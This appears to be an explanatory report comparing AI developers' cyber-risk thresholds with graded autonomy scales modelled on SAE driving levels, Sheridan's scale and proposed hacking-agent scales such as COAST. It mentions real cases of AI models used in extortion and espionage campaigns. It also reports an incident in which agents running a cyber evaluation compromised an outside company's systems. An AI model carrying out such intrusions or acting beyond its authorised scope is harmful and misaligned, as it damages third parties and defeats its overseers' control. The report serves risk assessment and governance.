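# Graded Scales of AI Autonomy in Cyber Operations

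## What dispute are graded autonomy scales meant to settle?

Graded scales of AI autonomy in cyber operations rate AI systems in steps, by how much of a cyberattack they carry out without human direction. At the lowest step a person does the hacking and the AI answers questions, while at the highest the AI is given a goal and carries out the attack on its own. Researchers have proposed these scales as an alternative to the yes-or-no tests that AI developers now use to decide whether a model needs special protection. Several of the scales are modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

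People disagree about what a yes-or-no test of whether an AI model is hazardous should check. It could check whether the model has a particular dangerous skill, such as finding unknown flaws in software, or whether it can run a whole attack alone. Either test is a binary trigger, because its result alone decides whether the model counts as hazardous. The choice of test determines when a company has to hold a product back and who loses access to it.

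### The stages of an attack

Breaking into a company's network takes a series of steps, which security specialists call a kill chain. The intruder picks a target and does reconnaissance, learning which machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. To get in, the intruder may use code (an exploit) that takes advantage of a software flaw (a vulnerability), or send a phishing message that persuades an employee to open a malicious file. A first foothold rarely gives much control, so the intruder raises their privileges from ordinary user to administrator and moves from machine to machine until they reach what they came for. They might then steal files, encrypt data for ransom or stop a plant from working. The intruder has to avoid notice throughout.

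A component skill is the ability to carry out one part of an attack. An end-to-end operation is the whole attack, from choosing or studying the target to the final effect. Besides component skills, an operation requires someone to decide which lead to follow, when to drop it and what to do when a stolen password fails.

Developers test the two differently. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the main methods. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an AI agent gets a contained puzzle with a clear goal, such as breaking into one machine. A cyber range is a simulated network where the agent must complete several stages in a row. Ranges are more realistic, but they often have no defenders, so success there is weaker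 evidence than it looks.

A model with strong skills can still have a poor record on whole operations. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each of an operation's seven stages. If failures are independent and it has one attempt, it will complete all seven slightly less than half the time. A person who steps in at the stage where the model fails can turn many of those failures into break-ins.

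### What a threshold does

Most large AI developers have published a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. The company names the risks, sets in advance the threshold at which extra precautions become necessary, and tests its models against that threshold. When a model reaches it, the company may have to train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who can use it, guard the files that contain it, or delay its release.

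Developers could base the threshold on training compute, which is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, or on risk, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. Most cyber thresholds are therefore based on capability, meaning what a model can do, though some start from the harmful outcome and work backwards.

The Frontier Model Forum finds developers converging on two cyber thresholds. In the first, a model significantly enables people with little security training to carry out sophisticated attacks. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning the improvement in what a human attacker achieves with the AI. In the second, an AI system carries out an entire attack without human intervention. The Forum treats autonomy as a separate danger because of the scale it allows. The number and expertise of human operators limit an ordinary hacking campaign, whereas an autonomous system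 could work continuously and against many targets at once.

Component skills count as evidence for both. Of the five abilities that the Forum lists as strong indicators, four are parts of an attack: planning it, discovering a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it), developing complex malware and escalating privileges. The fifth is a complete autonomous attack on a hardened target, one whose owners have patched and configured it to resist intruders. Nearly every company in the Forum's survey also treats zero-day discovery by itself as a major marker.

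### OpenAI's "or" and Meta's outcomes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) joins a skill test to an operation test at each of its two cyber levels, High and Critical.

| Level | Skill test | Operation test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before release |
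| Critical | Finding flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and building working zero-day exploits for them, with no human stepping in | Planning and carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, with "only a high level desired goal" to go on | OpenAI must have safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones |

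The two tests are joined by "or", so a model reaches the level by passing either one. At High, OpenAI presents them as ways a model might remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, while at Critical each is sufficient on its own. The skill test at Critical also requires autonomy, since the model must find the flaws and build the exploits by itself. It differs from the operation test in how much of the attack the model carries out. OpenAI puts the ability to pursue a long series of actions without human direction in a separate category, "Long-range Autonomy", which it studies but has not given a threshold.

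The "or" had practical consequences in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra, which it was about to release, as its first model at the Critical level. The published evidence was about exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Because the model might have seen those answers in training, OpenAI built a fresh set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and Astra found and used two zero-days during that test. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page file, and it went from an unprivileged user to full control of a hardened operating system. None of these examples is a complete campaign from reconnaissance to stolen data, but under the "or" OpenAI did not need one to make the designation. The company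 delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its safeguards, then released Astra on 3 September with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

That rating, and thus OpenAI's most important cyber decision of 2026, rested on thresholds worded in April 2025. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would update the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

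OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical tests almost word for word in the upper two of its three cyber tiers. But the legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the same test can be used for both levels of harm, its wording gives little idea of how much harm a model that meets it might do.

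In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which updated the company's earlier framework in April 2026, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to them and then assesses how far a model would contribute. A model is High if its deployment "could substantially contribute" to any such scenario. It is Critical if further development alone could do so, or if deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Each of the three cyber outcomes involves large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, whether through an attack that AI has made easier or cheaper, the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software, or fraud and extortion at scale.

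The April revision changed the first of these outcomes considerably. Meta's older text, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduced in February, described the "automated end-to-end compromise" of a corporate network that followed best security practice. The new text drops automation from the outcome and requires only that the target have security typical of its class. It lists autonomous intrusion as one example of an enabling capability, alongside mass personalised phishing, malware that evades detection and rapid mapping of networks. A model that let human hackers carry out a disastrous attack with far fewer resources could therefore cross Meta's threshold without running an operation alone. The drawback is that Meta has to judge what counts as a substantial contribution, in scenarios whose detailed steps it does not publish.

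### The case for each trigger

The main argument for skill triggers is that they give earlier warning. Models tend to acquire component skills before they can link them into an operation, and developers can test those skills repeatedly on contained tasks. A company that acts when a model learns to write exploits has some chance of preparing before anyone combines that skill with the rest of an attack.

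Defenders need the same skills as attackers. Both attacks and repairs begin with finding a vulnerability, and a test of that skill doesn't show which will follow. For example, OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers, with wider defensive access to come later, and expected its safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. Restrictions triggered early can therefore leave some systems unpatched for longer.

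Operation triggers are closer to the event people fear. They would also interfere less with ordinary defensive work, since a developer who asks an AI to find bugs in a program is not asking it to break into a network and steal files. They would not separate defensive from criminal use perfectly, because companies hire security testers to attack their systems from end to end, and those testers would want the same tool as a criminal.

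The more serious objection is that an operation trigger may fire too late, because attackers can do damage without complete automation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recount two cases from Anthropic's investigations in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign in which AI executed 80–90% of the tactical operations. Because people took part in both, neither would count as an autonomous attack on a strict reading of "without human intervention". However, the cases show only how the attackers used the models, which may have been capable of more.

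Many frameworks relax the condition to include attacks that are "fully, or mostly" automated, as the Frontier Model Forum puts it. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much automation counts as "mostly".

On this evidence, the objection that the trigger comes too late is stronger than the objection that it restricts defenders. A developer can reduce the burden on defenders by giving vetted users more access, as OpenAI intends to do, but it has fewer remedies once a widely available model has helped someone break into a network. This is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and a company that values rapid patching more could prefer the later trigger on the same facts.

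### The objection to a single line

Skill triggers and operation triggers both draw one line between hazardous and acceptable models. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object to drawing such a line. They argue that developers treat thresholds as strict "yes/no" points, whereas risk management in other fields uses ranges of outcomes and their likelihoods. A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a model is to the threshold, and it is awkward to update with new evidence. It also suits language models badly, because the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

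OpenAI's practice supports this to some extent. The company says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. This is prudent, but it also means that OpenAI can act some way below the threshold its documents describe, and an outsider cannot easily tell how far below.

Vague wording makes the line even harder to find. Jackson and colleagues point to "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably", which companies seldom define and whose meanings can shift as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, concedes that developers must use their judgement about what uplift is "significant", and that this makes companies hard to compare. Firmer definitions are possible. Magic, an AI coding company, set part of its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost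 of certain attacks for an expert. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity on key tasks, but a later version dropped the number, and the Berkeley team could not establish why.

Jackson and colleagues also object that companies often measure a new model against earlier AI models rather than against people working without AI, so a series of small increases can pass as normal. The thresholds often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. They also think that developers pay too much attention to spectacular scenarios, such as the automated compromise of a fully patched network, and too little to the ordinary techniques that AI is already improving. In January 2026 they classed such a compromise as a low-probability event. Their point about ordinary techniques does not depend on that estimate, which looks doubtful after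 the incident later that year at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised an outside company's systems.

Existing frameworks have some gradation. OpenAI's has two levels, and Microsoft's had four in January 2026, from Low to Critical, with partial automation of "discrete tasks" at Medium. But each level is another yes-or-no test, and the levels combine the attacker's skill, the strength of the target, the damage and the degree of automation, so a model can move up because of any one of these.

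A graded autonomy scale would measure one of them separately. An evaluator would ask how much of an attack the model runs and how often a person has to direct it, instead of asking whether the model can run the attack alone. The 2025 espionage campaign would then have a position on the scale instead of falling just outside a definition. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds based on probabilities and do not propose such a scale, but their criticism allows for one.

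Even with a graded scale, someone would have to choose the level at which a developer must act. A model might write excellent zero-day exploits on request and do nothing else. It would rate low on a scale based on the share of the operation it carries out, because a person has to do the rest of the attack, but a skill test might put it at the highest level of danger. It is therefore unclear whether grading resolves the dispute between skill triggers and operation triggers or only moves it to the choice of a level.

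## What do the driving-automation levels measure, and how well have they worked?

The levels for self-driving cars, which several of the cyber scales copy, come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Engineers usually call it J3016. SAE, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries, first issued J3016 in 2014 to give engineers, lawyers, journalists and the public common terms for what a driving system does and what the person in the car still has to do.

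### How SAE divides up the driving

SAE first defines the job that the person and the machine share, which it calls the "dynamic driving task". This is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, signalling and planning manoeuvres. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel.

A system's level depends on how much of this task it performs, who provides the fallback, and the conditions the system is designed to work in. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain, and they can include types of road, speeds, weather, light and geographical areas. The fallback is the response when the system breaks down or reaches the limits of those conditions. A person can often take the wheel and drive on, while a machine brings the car to a stable stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder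 and switching on the hazard lights.

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
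| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A car with automatic emergency braking can be at Level 0, because the system brakes only for a moment and the driver does all the sustained driving. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, is Level 1. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

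At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must be able to take over on request, and the car will keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. In SAE's example, a traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash and prompts the person to steer around it. At Level 4 the system never depends on anyone taking over. If the motorway ends and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car stops safely by itself. The usual example is the robotaxis of Waymo, an American company, and Božović (2026) assumes that rating in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere that a typically skilled person could, though it might have to pull over and wait out a flood or a white-out.

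The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September, drops the levels' short names. Level 4, formerly "high driving automation", is now "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The new wording is clumsier, but unlike the old name, it makes clear what people have to do.

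### Roles, with no percentages

Each level describes what the person must do while the system is on. A higher level doesn't mean that the system does a larger share of the driving. A Level 2 system might steer and control the speed for 99 kilometres of a 100-kilometre trip, but it is still Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road for all 99. A Level 4 valet-parking feature might drive only the last 200 metres.

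For the same reason, the 2021 edition forbids fractions such as Level 2.5. A Level 3 feature that can pull over by itself in most situations remains Level 3, because a person still has to be ready for the other situations.

SAE also says the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and Level 4 is no better or more sophisticated than Level 3. For example, driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on closed tracks where nothing can get in the way, whereas a Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The levels have also not arrived in order. Safe Self Drive's consumer guide *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026) describes Level 3 as stalling in private cars while Level 4 robotaxis spread across major cities.

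The disclaimer is a little too strong. Each step up relieves the person of some duty or removes a limit on where the system works, so the levels are ordered in that respect. They don't rank technical difficulty or safety, because the difficulty depends so much on the conditions. SAE acknowledges that it combined two independent questions, the division of roles and the operating conditions, into one set of levels for simplicity. It therefore asks anyone describing a system to state both the level and the conditions.

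Under SAE's rules, the manufacturer assigns a system's level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A Level 5 car that encounters a road it cannot handle does not drop to Level 4. Likewise, a person who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the one who is ready to take over.

### Older scales

Engineers were grading automation long before there were self-driving cars to grade. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels that are still widely used. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) lists ten such steps under Sheridan's name, in a version from the American Bureau of Shipping:

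1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It informs the human only if asked.
9. It informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

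This scale describes who has authority over a decision. The important change for a supervisor comes between steps 5 and 6. At step 5, the machine acts only if someone agrees, an arrangement now often called an approval gate. At step 6, it acts unless someone objects in time, so a distracted supervisor allows the action by default. SAE's levels don't include this distinction because nobody can approve every steering movement.

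The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a coarser approach in 2008, with four modes for all kinds of unmanned vehicles. Under remote control, a person who can see the vehicle steers it continuously. In teleoperation, the person relies on the vehicle's sensors and either steers or sets one small goal after another. A semi-autonomous vehicle operates by itself between human interventions, and a fully autonomous one completes its mission without intervention, "within a defined scope". NIST's highest mode is therefore limited in scope, like SAE's Level 4. The National Academies, citing an early paper from the NIST project, add that an evaluation must also consider the complexity of the task and the environment.

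Shipping has several more scales. The one from Bureau Veritas, a certification agency, specifies whether the human or the system does each of four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In its middle degree, the system does everything except decide. A British code of practice allows different functions aboard the same vessel to have different levels. The National Academies conclude that car levels do not transfer directly to ships because conditions at sea are too different.

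Others have borrowed SAE's levels anyway. *Autonomy*, a guide from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), adapts the six levels to technology in general, from "Manual" to "Machine only". It keeps the division between human and machine but has no equivalent of SAE's operating conditions. Without them, a script that renames files unattended and a system that runs a power station unattended would get the same rating.

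### The case against levels

The best-known attack on autonomy levels came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the board's task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels, concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process", and recommended that the Defense Department abandon the levels.

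Its main criticism was that levels direct attention to the machine, when the result depends on how the machine and its operators work together. Program managers had treated the levels as steps to work through in order. The resulting vehicles could perform particular functions but handled unexpected situations badly, and some new capabilities needed so many extra staff and so much training that the costs were unsustainable. Platforms with more autonomy had also failed in new ways, and some of these failures led to deaths from friendly fire.

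The task force also thought that levels misdescribe how these systems work. It saw autonomy as a continuum, running from complete human control to high-level oversight of a machine that does most things itself. A system performs several functions at once and may need a human for some of them, so no single level describes a whole mission. A drone might fly its route unaided while an operator decides what the camera should follow, and this division of work could change when the drone came in to land.

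Instead of using levels, the task force proposed that designers state which decisions the human makes and which the computer does, in each phase of a mission and for each rank of user, from the vehicle operator to the mission commander. It also wanted them to state the trade-offs they were making. For example, a system tuned to give precise results in familiar situations tends to be brittle in unfamiliar ones. A few years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) still presented the framework to the defence industry as the starting point for the Pentagon's work.

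The Board was writing before J3016 existed, and part of the criticism doesn't apply to SAE's scheme. SAE defines each level by what both the human and the machine do. It also rates a feature while it is switched on, rather than the whole car, so one trip can include Level 1 on a country road, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 in the car park. The scheme can therefore handle changes between phases of a trip, but it doesn't help much when several functions run at once with different amounts of supervision.

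Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have a further objection, especially to Level 3. At that level, a person who has stopped paying attention to the road must be able to start again within seconds, and people are bad at this. SAE can reply that its classification only describes the intended roles, whether or not people fill them. That reply is consistent, but it means that a Level 3 label says very little about whether the arrangement is safe.

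Defenders of the levels mostly argue that they provide a shared vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, a 2024 SAE report, credits the standard with giving engineers common terms and describes how later editions added human roles, fleets and remote assistance centres. It concedes that the scheme has had trouble with hybrid systems. The vocabulary has spread. By 2018, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, the US Department of Transportation was using the six levels in its federal policy, which made them the de facto global standard. FAME's *SAE taxonomy of driving automation* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, labels them the "current consensus".

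The two sides partly have different uses in mind. The Board wanted help with designing machines, and a single number is too crude for that. A crude number works well for a buyer who needs to know whether to keep watching the road, as long as the number is clear. SAE has had to work to make its levels clear. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 among that year's main revisions, and five years later SAE had to drop the levels' names.

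### When the law depends on a level

SAE's 2021 edition describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", and the 2026 edition adds that it "is not a safety standard". Lawmakers have used them in laws anyway, because they needed a way to distinguish cars that help the driver from cars that replace the driver. SAE notes that some American states define "autonomous" vehicles roughly as those at Level 3 or above.

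California's permit rules cover systems at Level 3 and above but leave out Level 2, on the reasoning that a driver who is watching the road is still the driver. Tesla's Autopilot is the well-known example of a system the rules leave out. Safe Self Drive lists it as Level 2, so the person behind the wheel has to supervise it throughout.

A rule of this kind doesn't depend on how much of the driving the system does. A company can improve a Level 2 system until it rarely needs correcting, and the permit rules still won't apply as long as the company designs it for a supervising driver. As the system improves, the driver has less reason to pay attention, so the legal category may fit worst when the technology is most capable. The car industry's unofficial term "Level 2+" reflects this mismatch. SAE's rules don't include the term, but a company can use it to advertise something more than Level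 2 without taking on the duties of Level 3.

SAE does stop companies from avoiding a higher level by putting a test driver behind the wheel. A car designed for Level 4 can't be called Level 2 just because an employee is supervising it during testing. But the rule depends on the company's intentions, which the regulator has to learn largely from the company.

China has gone furthest in tying detailed duties to the levels. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) describes a new standard as the country's first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) on 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking. A system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive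 driver, and manufacturers must tell users the system's level and limits, and when the user's role changes.

A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over. This partly answers the human-factors objection, because the car has to check that somebody is filling the role the level assigns. Ji Xuehong, an academic at North China University of Technology, said in the newspaper article that the standard also settles a long argument about blame. According to Ji, the manufacturer is responsible for accidents the vehicle causes within its operating conditions, but the driver becomes responsible if they fail to take over within 10 seconds of a warning.

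China seems to make better use of the levels, because the level determines which requirements apply and the requirements themselves deal with safety. California also uses the levels to decide which systems need a permit, but a system that stays at Level 2 doesn't need one, and it falls outside the new Chinese standard too. Neither jurisdiction has found a way to make the level itself a measure of danger.

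### What carries over to hacking

SAE's attention to roles is the most useful thing to borrow. An evaluator can ask who decides what to do next in an attack, who notices that something has gone wrong and who fixes it. The last question, about fallback, is especially revealing. If a stolen password fails and the AI waits for a person to suggest another way in, the person is still doing an essential part of the work, even if the AI typed every command.

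SAE's practice of stating the conditions alongside the level also applies to cyber operations. "Runs an attack without help" means little unless the evaluator adds what sort of network it was and whether anyone was defending it. SAE's practice of rating a feature in use applies too, since an AI system that could run an attack alone may spend most of its time answering questions. A system's capability level is the highest level at which it can work, and its operational level is the level at which someone uses it in a given attack.

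Much of the rest depends on features specific to driving. A car performs one task, made up of the same few activities on every trip. An attack is a series of different tasks whose order depends on what the intruder finds, so an AI might need no help with reconnaissance but constant help with moving between machines. The Defense Science Board's objection to giving a whole mission one level therefore applies more strongly to hacking than to driving.

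SAE can also leave the choice of destination out of its definition of the driving task, because that choice has little to do with how well the car drives. In a cyberattack, choosing the victim and what to steal is a large part of the operation. A cyber scale that copied SAE's definition would give its top rating to a system that waits for a person to make both choices.

An attacker also lacks a bounded setting. Manufacturers design Level 3 and Level 4 features not to switch on outside their intended conditions, but nothing comparable confines an attacker's AI to the networks it handles well. Defenders can also change the conditions during an attack, whereas a car doesn't normally face an opponent who changes the road. Level 5 is similarly hard to apply to hacking. It has a fairly clear meaning for cars because an ordinary driver can manage almost any road, but no human hacker can break into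 every network, so there is no natural benchmark for "full" automation of hacking.

Failure is also easier to tolerate in hacking. A car that got one trip in ten wrong would be unusable, but an attacker who sends an AI against a hundred networks may be content with ten break-ins, unless the failures alert the other victims. SAE's Level 4 requires the system to handle the fallback whenever it is needed, which is therefore a stricter condition than many attackers would set.

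The manufacturer's declaration is the hardest feature of the driving scale to replace in a cyber scale. A carmaker knows whether it designed a system to work without a driver. The developer of a general-purpose model has usually not designed it to attack anyone, and a criminal who builds an attack tool around the model will not publish a specification. Evaluators therefore have to infer the level from tests and traces of real attacks, although SAE says tests cannot conclusively establish a level even for a car.

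## How do the proposed cyber scales define their levels?

Most of the proposed cyber scales rank systems either by which stages of an attack the system handles or by who makes the decisions while it runs. The two methods can rank the same system very differently. A simple script can work through several stages of an attack without deciding anything, while an AI system that only does reconnaissance may choose every step itself.

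### Automation and autonomy

In robotics, an automated system carries out steps that somebody set in advance, while an autonomous system chooses its own steps to suit a situation that nobody planned for. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, applied this distinction to hacking. He works at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI hacking tools. A factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times is automated, and so is an older web scanner, which crawls a site and flags whatever matches a list of known flaws. An AI agent can pick out the parts of the site that look promising, write its own exploit and work out from the response whether it succeeded. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) uses a similar distinction, treating a system as autonomous if it makes independent decisions in unpredictable conditions.

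Mayoral-Vilches is mainly worried about marketing that overstates a tool's autonomy. In June 2025, the company XBOW announced that its AI system had topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies for a reward. XBOW's blog described the system as "fully autonomous", but the company's security team had reviewed the reports before submitting them. He argues that customers who believe such descriptions may stop supervising a tool that still needs supervision.

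Five years earlier, Ko (2020) had used "autonomy" in a different sense in *Cyber Autonomy*. He was writing after the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs found and repaired software flaws, and attacked one another, without human help. He proposed four phases of maturity for defensive tools. In the first, the tools combine data from many machines. In the second, they respond to simple events by fixed rules. In the third, they find problems in real time with some understanding of the organisation they protect. In the fourth, they carry out a strategy that the user describes in plain language.

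Ko uses "autonomy" to mean the user's independence from technical experts. It "is not full automation", because a person still sets the strategy. Ko wanted this for defenders, who in 2018 took 39 days on average to patch a vulnerable system, but he recognised that attackers could use the same capabilities. If attackers reached his last phase, a person with no technical skill could state a goal and the tools would do the rest, which is something developers' thresholds are meant to catch.

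### Levels built from stages

Mayoral-Vilches adapted his six levels partly from SAE's. He divides security work into four stages, including scanning (finding vulnerabilities) and mitigating (applying countermeasures). For each level, he marks the stages that a system performs by itself.

| Level | Name | Plans | Scans | Exploits | Mitigates | His example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | No | No | No | No | Impossible in practice |
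| 1 | Manual | No | No | No | No | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Yes | No | No | No | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None yet |

These are mostly tools for penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made exploits that a person chooses and runs. PentestGPT suggests the next step, and a person carries it out. CAI, an open-source framework from Alias Robotics, combines several specialised AI agents under a human supervisor.

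The four stages do not separate all six levels, because Levels 0 and 1 have no stages marked and Levels 4 and 5 have all of them. Only the written definitions distinguish Level 4 from Level 5. At Level 5, the AI handles "all cybersecurity tasks in all conditions without human intervention". Mayoral-Vilches compares a Level 4 system to an SAE Level 4 car, which works only in certain conditions, and adds that the system still needs human oversight.

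This comparison misstates SAE's levels. A Level 4 car never depends on a person within its intended conditions, so a hacking system that still needs oversight is closer to SAE's Level 3. The mismatch leaves a gap in the cyber scale. An agent that breaks into small, poorly defended networks without supervision has less oversight than Level 4 calls for, but it cannot be Level 5 because it does not work in all conditions. A regulator would want a level for this kind of system, since it could do a great deal of damage long before anyone built one that worked everywhere.

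Mayoral-Vilches also rules out Level 5 for any system whose work a person can veto at any point, even if the review takes place afterwards. A system that cannot proceed without a human click is Level 3 at most. He places XBOW and CAI at Levels 3 to 4. He has a commercial interest in how the two compare, but he applies the veto rule to his own company's framework and calls it "semi-autonomous".

The veto rule makes sense for a buyer, who has to pay for the reviewer's time, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. XBOW's staff checked the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, after the system had found the flaws and run automated checks on them. A criminal using a similar system would not need to file reports, and any review would come after the system had found a way in.

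The choice of stages has the same bias. The stages describe a thorough security test, which only partly overlaps with an attack. An attacker has no reason to mitigate anything, so a system that planned an intrusion, found the flaws and exploited them without help would reach only Level 3 in the table. The table also has no column for what happens after the first break-in, such as moving between machines or stealing files.

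Later papers have kept the level numbers but changed their meanings. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) reprints the table but redefines the levels by the person's role and gives them names closer to SAE's, such as "Conditional Automation" for Level 3. In the table, a Level 2 system only plans, but under the new definitions it can also scan for vulnerabilities under supervision. A professional who uses Metasploit without any AI is at Level 1 in the table and Level 0 under the new definitions.

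*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) also uses the scale, and still places current systems at Levels 3 to 4 because people must review vulnerabilities before submission. It lists four abilities that systems still need for Level 5: confirming that repairs have worked, adjusting the scope of a test as they discover new machines, guaranteeing that they will cause no accidental damage, and producing evidence that regulators accept. A criminal needs none of these, so a system that falls short of Level 5 because regulators would reject its evidence could still be able to empty a company's file servers.

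### Levels built from decisions

Securify's *COAST* (Cybersecurity Operations Autonomy Scale for Tooling), published as version 1.0 in 2026, uses two questions that apply to any security job: who decides what to do next, and what triggers human involvement. It leaves out stages because, as the Dutch security company points out, security professionals do very different kinds of work. No list of stages fits both moving through a client's network and taking apart a piece of malware.

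| Level | Who decides the next step | What the system can do | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL0 | A person | One fixed operation at a time | Starts every action |
| CL1 | Rules that a person wrote | Repeat one type of operation on new items it finds | Writes the rules in advance |
| CL2 | Rules that a person wrote | Chain different types of operation together | Writes the rules in advance |
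| CL3 | The system | Choose among the tools provided | Approves high-impact actions |
| CL4 | The system | Also write new tools that act on the target | Approves high-impact actions |
| CL5 | The system | Pursue the goal without asking | Sets the goal and scope, then has no required role |

Suppose a tester wants to get into a company's network. At CL0, the tester scans one machine and reads the result. A CL1 tool also scans every other machine it discovers, and a CL2 tool checks each one for known flaws as soon as the scan finishes. At CL3, an AI agent decides whether the mail server or the website looks more promising. If none of its tools work on the website, a CL4 agent can write one that does, but it has to ask before taking any high-impact action, while a CL5 agent does not.

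No level below CL3 requires AI. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread for months with nobody watching it, but it would rate no higher than CL2 because a person wrote all its rules. An evaluator can distinguish automation from autonomy by asking, for any step, whether a person wrote the rule that selected it. The answer indicates little about damage, as Securify stresses.

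COAST's upper levels are less consistent because they combine two measures, capability and the need for approval, in one set of numbers, much as SAE's levels combine the division of roles with the operating conditions. Between CL3 and CL4, the system gains the ability to write new tools, but the approval gates stay the same. Between CL4 and CL5, the gates disappear. An agent that had only its original tools but needed no approval would seem to belong at CL5, above a CL4 agent that can write its own exploits and is probably more capable. The scale also depends heavily on which actions count as high-impact. If the list is short, a CL4 agent could run almost unattended.

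Even at CL5, the highest level, a person sets the goal and the scope before the run begins. Securify deliberately defines no level for a system without any scope. This limit suits authorised testing, where the client names the systems that the tester may touch, but it fits crime less well. A gang could tell an agent to find any company likely to pay a ransom, and the scale could only place that agent at CL5, the same level as an agent confined to testing one client's website.

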